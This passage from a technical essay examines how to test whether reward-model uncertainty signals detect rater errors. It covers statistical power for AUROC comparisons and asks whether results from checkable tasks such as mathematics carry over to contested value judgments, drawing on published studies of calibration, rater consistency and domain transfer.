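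Another experiment by Banerjee and colleagues shows the value of repeated runs. They trained 80 copies of a small language model with an uncertainty penalty and 80 without, then scored them with a larger reward model. The average score was 0.34 with the penalty and 0.31 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the variance was 0.012 with the penalty and 0.076 without it. If the scores were normally distributed, the version without the penalty would have scored higher in about 46% of comparisons between single runs. Such a comparison also couldn't have shown the penalty's main benefit, which was more consistent scores.

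Methods that produce different scores also make different errors. An AUROC computed on each method's own errors measures how well the method detects them, which is useful in practice, but it does not isolate the quality of the uncertainty signal. The experimenter can add a second analysis that uses every signal to predict the errors of one shared reward model. If a signal performs best only on its own method's errors, those errors may have been easier to detect.

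### How small a difference a test can detect

For an AUROC of A measured on n₁ errors and n₀ correct judgments, a standard formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 gives the standard error as

√( [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀) ),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

An AUROC of 0.70 measured on 1,000 comparisons, 290 of them errors, has a standard error of 0.019. If two methods are tested on separate samples of this size, the difference between their AUROCs has a standard error of 0.019 × √2, or 0.027, and a 95% margin of about ±0.053. A difference of 0.02 is therefore too small to show which method is better. Each sample would need about 7,000 comparisons to reduce the margin to ±0.02.

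Testing both methods on the same comparisons helps, because a sample that happens to be easy raises both AUROCs. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the margin falls to about 0.024, which is still too wide to detect a difference of 0.02. At a correlation of 0.9, the margin is 0.017, just narrow enough to detect it.

The paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the difference between two methods' AUROCs without assuming a correlation between them. The experimenter draws 1,000 comparisons with replacement from the original 1,000, computes both AUROCs on that sample and records the difference, then repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval. When several comparisons share a prompt, the experimenter should draw whole prompts. RM-Bench has 11,943 comparisons but only 1,327 prompts, so treating the comparisons as independent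 would make the interval too narrow. The experimenter also needs to resample the repeated training runs, or the interval will apply only to one set of trained models.

The test is less precise for better reward models because they make fewer errors. A model that gets 90% of RewardBench right makes about 300 errors, so an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.018. At 95% accuracy, the standard error is 0.024. Splitting the errors by whether the raters also made them leaves fewer in each group. In the earlier example, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a standard error of 0.025 for the 160 errors that the model repeated from its raters.

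### Whether any comparison meets the conditions

| Condition | *RewardUQ* | Pan and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting models and data | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal tuning | no | similar ranges | only one method |
| Repeated training runs reported | no | no | no |
| Score margin as a baseline | no | does not apply to ratings | no |
| Reference better informed than raters | in some categories | no | in some categories |
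| Results split by rater error | no | no | no |

No published comparison appears to meet all the conditions. The gap in the last row is the most serious, because a method that ranks first overall could still be the worst at finding mistakes the reward model learned from the raters. Current evidence supports developers starting with a good reward model and sending uncertain pairs, rather than random ones, to a stronger judge. It does not show that any of these methods detects raters' mistakes better than the score margin does.

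## Carrying results over to value judgments that cannot be checked

A man asks an AI system whether to tell his father, who wants to stay hopeful, that he has only months to live. One answer advises him to tell the truth and the other advises him to wait until his father asks. A reward model has to score both, but no checker can say which is better, and doctors, nurses and philosophers disagree. A developer who wants to rely on the model's uncertainty here has to argue from questions with known answers:

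1. The signal finds the reward model's errors on checkable tasks.
2. Those errors have the same causes as errors in value judgments.
3. The signal responds to these causes, and not to something else that accompanies errors on checkable tasks.
4. Therefore, the signal will find errors in value judgments.

### How well the premises hold

There is fair evidence that uncertainty predicts errors on checkable tasks when the errors come from limited data. *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (2026) gave seven frontier language models measurements of a property for between 30 and 1,000 molecules and asked them to predict it for others. The models' stated uncertainty ranked their errors about as well as the uncertainty from classical statistical methods. But the models learned from laboratory measurements, which don't contain human misconceptions. It is still unproven that uncertainty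 predicts the mistakes a reward model learned from its raters, even on checkable tasks.

The second premise is only partly true. A mathematical mistake usually contradicts something else. If someone solves 3x + 2 = 17 and gets x = 4, putting 4 back into the equation gives 14, not 17. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used contradictions like this to find mistakes where nobody could judge correctness directly. The researchers found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations to equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to his record.

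The bail case shows that errors in value judgments can also leave contradictions. Carelessness, sensitivity to wording and ignorance of the facts cause errors in both mathematics and ethics, so a signal that detects these errors in one might detect them in the other.

A bias applied consistently produces no contradictions that would reveal it. Suppose raters give harm to foreigners half the weight of harm to fellow citizens. They prefer a policy that protects three citizens to one that protects five foreigners, because 3 is more than 2.5. With equal weights, they would prefer the other policy. Either set of weights gives each policy a single score, so neither can lead a rater to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model can fit preferences based on either set equally well, and with enough labels it will be confident in whichever one its raters used. Philosophers also disagree about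 whether favoring fellow citizens is a bias.

The third premise can fail even if the causes are the same. A signal might find errors in mathematics because it rises on long or unfamiliar solutions, but many value questions are short and familiar. People have written for centuries about whether it is right to lie to the dying, so a signal that measures distance from the training data could be low on the father's case whether or not the raters judged it well.

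### Three kinds of uncheckable question

A question that cannot be checked automatically is not necessarily a value question. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, call data unverifiable if no reasonably simple automatic procedure can verify the answer. Their main example is written mathematical proofs, which are either right or wrong. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, had a language model grade free-form answers in subjects such as medicine, economics and psychology by comparing them with experts' written answers. Two different models gave nearly the same grades. Their method extends checking to new subjects, but only where an expert has written an answer to compare against.

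| Kind of question | Example | What counts as an error | Source of reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts not yet known | Will this law lower rents by 2030? | forecasts that fit the eventual outcomes badly | waiting |
| Facts too costly to establish | Does this 400-page safety report omit a hazard? | a verdict that a full investigation would reverse | full investigation of a random sample |
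| Questions on which informed people differ | Should the son tell his father? | depends on the standard chosen | a survey or a panel, if anything |

The developer doesn't need the transfer argument for facts that are expensive but possible to establish. If the budget covers 200 full investigations, the developer can draw 200 reports at random from those the reward model will judge. The results then apply to the rest, within sampling error.

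One outcome rarely shows that a forecast was wrong. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable. But about 70 of 100 such events should happen, so an experimenter can find errors more easily in a group of forecasts than in a single one.

When informed people disagree, "error" could mean at least four things. The reward model might misestimate how many informed people prefer each answer. It might give a higher score to an answer that people would reject after more thought. It might score similar cases inconsistently. Or its judgment might be morally wrong, if moral questions have true answers. An experimenter can test for the first three, but nobody can supply reference labels for moral truth that all sides would accept.

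### Informed opinion as the standard

If the standard is the spread of informed opinion, the experimenter should not reduce it to a majority verdict. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) considers a predictor that gives the exact share of people who would choose each label. If 60% of informed people prefer one answer in every comparison, the predictor assigns that answer a probability of 60% each time and always picks the majority's choice. Its accuracy against majority labels is then 100%, so its expected calibration error is 0.40, even though its probabilities match the spread of opinion exactly.

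Adjusting a model's confidence to fit majority labels can make it fit the full spread of annotators' opinions less well. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, simulated three groups of items, one of which split annotators 70 to 30. Temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's confidence by one factor, lowered the calibration error against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the error against labels drawn from the full spread of opinion from 6.3% to 9.6%.

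In tests of their remedy on images and sentence pairs, fitting the same factor to one randomly chosen annotator's label per item worked as well as fitting it to the full distribution of labels. An experimenter could therefore set a reward model's overall confidence using one informed person's label per comparison, but would still need several people per comparison to find out which ones the model gets wrong.

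A reward model with a single score per answer also cannot distinguish strong disagreement from indifference. The best-fitting score gap is zero when half of informed people strongly prefer one answer and the other half strongly prefer its rival, but also when the answers are nearly identical and nobody cares which one wins. *RewardUQ* assumes one fixed reward function plus random noise, which is reasonable for a question with one right answer but doubtful for the father's case.

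### Whether raters have stable preferences

People may not have a settled opinion for the model to learn. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets in which the same people rated identical or similar items more than once. One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to a reworded version.

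When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from one of the datasets, PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The effect had a direction, because the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. (The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but its analysis reports them as the gap between the two groups.)

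This is a serious problem for a test of uncertainty. If the reference label for almost one prompt in five depends on whose ratings are used, the choice of annotators could change the apparent error rate more than any difference between uncertainty methods does.

Consistent annotators may still be wrong. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and also raises the average, so the way people use the scale could explain part of the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks cannot detect a person who always misreads a criterion the same way, for example taking "helpful" to mean "informative". They also leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

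An opposing view is that some judgments deserve more weight because of how people reached them. The philosopher John Rawls gave a special role in ethics to considered judgments, which people make when they are calm and informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. In the deliberative polls developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers questions about an issue, reads balanced briefing material, questions experts, discusses the issue in small groups and then answers again. On this view, it does not matter much that people construct their preferences when asked, because they can still construct them well or badly.

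A deliberating panel could supply reference labels for testing whether a reward model's uncertainty is high where more thought would reverse the raters' verdict. The experimenter would train the model on quick judgments, then ask at least two panels, with no contact between them, to judge comparisons left out of training. Suppose each panel reverses the quick verdict on 20 of 100 comparisons. Random reversals would overlap on about four comparisons, so an overlap of 15 would show that deliberation moves people in a repeatable direction.

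Repeatable reversals could still come from slanted briefing material or from assumptions that everyone in the country shares. Discussion can also produce conformity, which is why the researchers in the psychiatry study described earlier did not treat agreement as proof. A panel is a good standard for what people would think after reflection, but treating its verdict as moral truth requires a further argument.

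### Tuning in one domain and testing in another

An experimenter can test part of the transfer argument by tuning the uncertainty signal in one checkable subject and measuring it in another. For example, they could choose the ensemble size and every other setting on mathematics problems, then test those settings unchanged on medical questions. In both subjects, the training labels should come from people who lacked the answers. If AUROC on the medical questions is 0.60 with the mathematics settings and 0.70 with settings chosen on other medical questions, the mathematics settings retain half of the improvement over chance, which is 0.50.

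Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, 2025) ran a version of this test on the confidence that language models state in their own answers. They trained GPT-4.1-mini on mathematics, trivia and general academic questions to state better-calibrated confidence. AUROC for separating right from wrong answers rose by 0.17 on new questions from the same sources, but by only 0.05 on three benchmarks from other domains.

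| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

TruthfulQA is the closest of the three to mistakes that raters share, and the only one on which calibration got worse. The training method may be partly responsible. Steyvers and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, measured how often the model repeated its most common answer, and set the target confidence to the accuracy they observed at that level of agreement. If the model gives the same answer every time, the target is therefore the same whether that answer is correct or a popular misconception, so this method cannot teach the model to tell the two apart.

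They also found that training a model to state its confidence in one answer did not reliably help it pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and training on the second task did not help with the first. The parallel is loose because a reward model compares two answers to one question, but confidence tuned on single ratings may not work for comparisons either.

Other studies also found large differences between subjects. In *OpenEstimate* (2025), language models estimated real-world quantities, and their stated uncertainty was a good guide to accuracy on health-survey data but not necessarily on data about companies or salaries. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a model to predict whether language models' answers were correct, and found that its predictions carried over better to new model families than to new datasets. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty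 Estimators* (2025) found the same weakness in estimators that read a model's internal states, and adding features that don't depend on the dataset only sometimes helped.

Process reward models grew more overconfident on harder mathematics, and in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), one such model made much larger errors on a set of geometry problems it had not trained on. The students in the weak-to-strong experiments also lost far more accuracy from moving between preference datasets than from the weak labels. Performance therefore normally drops when the subject changes, even when both subjects have right answers.

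### Whether methods keep their ranking

A developer who can't test uncertainty methods on value questions might choose the one that performs best on mathematics. This makes sense only if the ranking of methods is stable across subjects.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model without reinforcement learning to three versions trained with it. One version was rewarded for correct answers, one for correct answers with calibrated confidence, and one for giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The table gives AURC, the average error rate over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. The test sets differ in difficulty, so only the order within a column matters.

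| Reward in training | Trained on HotPotQA, same domain | Trained on HotPotQA, other domains | Trained on BigMath, same domain | Trained on BigMath, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Ranking by confidence | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

(HotPotQA consists of questions that require combining several facts, and BigMath of mathematics problems.)

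The same method wins in every column, but the order of the others changes. The untrained model comes last in both training domains, yet elsewhere it beats the model trained for correctness both times and the one trained for calibration once. A developer who had picked the second-best method on HotPotQA would have done worse in other domains than with no training. Luo and colleagues also designed the winning method. AURC depends on accuracy as well as confidence, so the method's lead doesn't come only from better uncertainty estimates.

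They then tried medical exam questions. They used 1,272 questions to set a confidence threshold for each model, aiming for 75% accuracy on the answers it kept, and tested the thresholds on 1,273 others. The model trained for ranking was right on 78.9% of the answers it kept (about 30 of 38), and the one trained for calibration on 72.2% (about 13 of 18). These are far too few answers to separate the two models. Setting the thresholds also required knowing the correct medical answers, and a developer would have no equivalent for value questions.

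For reward models, Pan and colleagues likewise found that the existing methods they tested performed inconsistently across datasets and measures. A test of whether the ranking of methods stays the same should compare more than four methods, because four have only 24 possible orders, and two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

### Hiding a checkable fact in a contested question

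A more direct test puts a checkable error inside a value judgment. Suppose a user asks whether it is fair to tax high earners at a higher rate. Two answers of the same length argue in similar words that it isn't. One claims that a person who earns a dollar above the threshold for a 40% bracket pays 40% on their whole income. This is a common misconception; the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold.

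Raters who share the misconception may prefer the answer that contains it, since it makes the tax sound more unfair. The experimenter trains the reward model on these raters' choices, then checks whether the model's uncertainty is high on new pairs where the raters preferred the answer with the false claim. Both answers take the same side, so the reference label does not depend on anyone's politics.

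Two variations would make the result more informative. In one, both answers argue that the tax is fair, which tests whether the signal works equally well for both political positions. In the other, the same misconception appears in answers to a neutral question about how tax brackets work. If AUROC is 0.75 on the neutral questions and 0.55 on the political ones, the signal detects factual errors but loses most of that ability when the subject is contested. That would leave little reason to trust it on the value judgments.

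If AUROC is 0.75 on both, a developer can expect the signal to detect some factual errors in political answers. That would be useful, because people often support a value judgment with a false claim. The result would not show whether the signal can detect when raters gave fairness too much or too little weight.

### Waiting for outcomes

Some questions that cannot be checked now, such as which of two forecasts is more accurate, can be checked later. An experimenter could ask raters to compare pairs of forecasts and the reasoning behind them, train a reward model on their choices, and record its uncertainty on new pairs. The answers could not leak into the experiment, because they would not exist yet. After the events, the experimenter could check the recorded uncertainty against the outcomes.

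Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked whether anything measurable today predicts which forecasters will prove accurate. They gave language models sets of logically related questions and measured how far the models' probabilities contradicted one another. A model contradicts itself, for example, if it gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. They compared each model's consistency with its Brier score on questions that had resolved after its training data ended.

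Consistency on conditional probabilities correlated with forecasting accuracy at more than 0.9, while some other consistency checks had almost no relation to it. These correlations compare whole models, so they help in choosing a forecaster but don't show which of its forecasts are wrong.

When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove contradictions, the models improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but not on other checks or in accuracy. Forecasts can also have a coherent bias. A forecaster that gives an event a 90% chance and its opposite 10% is perfectly consistent, even if the event was never going to happen.

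Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Waiting that long has a drawback, since the models they tested in 2024 are already out of date. Questions that resolve within weeks avoid this problem but may be a poor guide to questions about the next decade. With either kind of question, the outcome settles only the factual part of a value judgment. Even if rents fall by 2030, people can still disagree about whether the law was fair to landlords.

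### Why failure is stronger evidence than success

If a signal works in mathematics but fails in medicine, the experimenter should first rule out three less interesting explanations. The medical sample may contain too few errors. The reward model may know too little medicine, which training a second model on correct labels would reveal. Or the signal may still rank errors correctly and only need recalibrating, although recalibration requires labels that don't exist for value questions.

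If none of these explains the failure, the signal depended on something particular to mathematics. It may still work on value questions, but the developer can no longer argue that a signal which works on one subject will work on the next. Medicine is also closer to mathematics than ethics is, since medical and mathematical questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's values.

Success is weaker evidence because a model can succeed for the wrong reason. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested how well reward models carry over between 69 pairs of datasets, as a stand-in for the step from questions people can judge to questions they can't. One reward model, built on the language model LLaMA-30B and trained only on programming tasks, picked the better answer to 84% of questions about US history. It seemed to have learned to recognize when an answer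 follows the user's instructions.

Other tests contradicted that explanation. Some prompts told the model to follow an instruction but mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying it, and reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient answer higher. Across all the tests, their choices matched the correct label 66% of the time, but 70% of the time they matched a much simpler rule: pick the answer to which the original language model assigned a higher probability. Clymer and colleagues could not establish exactly what the reward models had learned, but the good result on history had not come from judging whether answers followed instructions.

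Calibration also worsened. With standard fine-tuning, the typical gap between stated probability and accuracy was 0.37 on the 15 hardest shifts, though Clymer and colleagues chose those shifts because models handled them badly. They add that a language model could do well on every task in their collection by imitating human judgment, so methods that succeed there may fail where human judgment is wrong.

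A calculation shows how unequal the two results are as evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a signal responds to causes of error that value judgments share. Such a signal would pass a test between two checkable subjects 90% of the time. Suppose a signal that responds to something else, such as difficulty, would pass 50% of the time. A pass raises the 20% to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 31%,

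while a failure lowers it to 5%.

A pass would be stronger evidence if the wrong kind of signal rarely passed. If that kind passed only 10% of the time, a pass would raise the 20% probability to 69%. The experimenter can try to make such passes rarer by matching the two subjects' questions for length, difficulty and familiarity, and by giving the raters a coherent bias.

For instance, a fictional charity could have a rulebook that counts every person it helps equally, while the raters work from an altered copy that counts each foreigner as half a person. The raters' choices would be consistent with each other, but the original rulebook would show which ones were wrong. If a signal missed these errors, we would have little reason to expect it to detect a similar bias in real moral judgments. Even if it detected them, the experimenter would need to check whether the reward model had just learned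 to prefer equal treatment in pretraining, for example by swapping the two rulebooks and rerunning the test.
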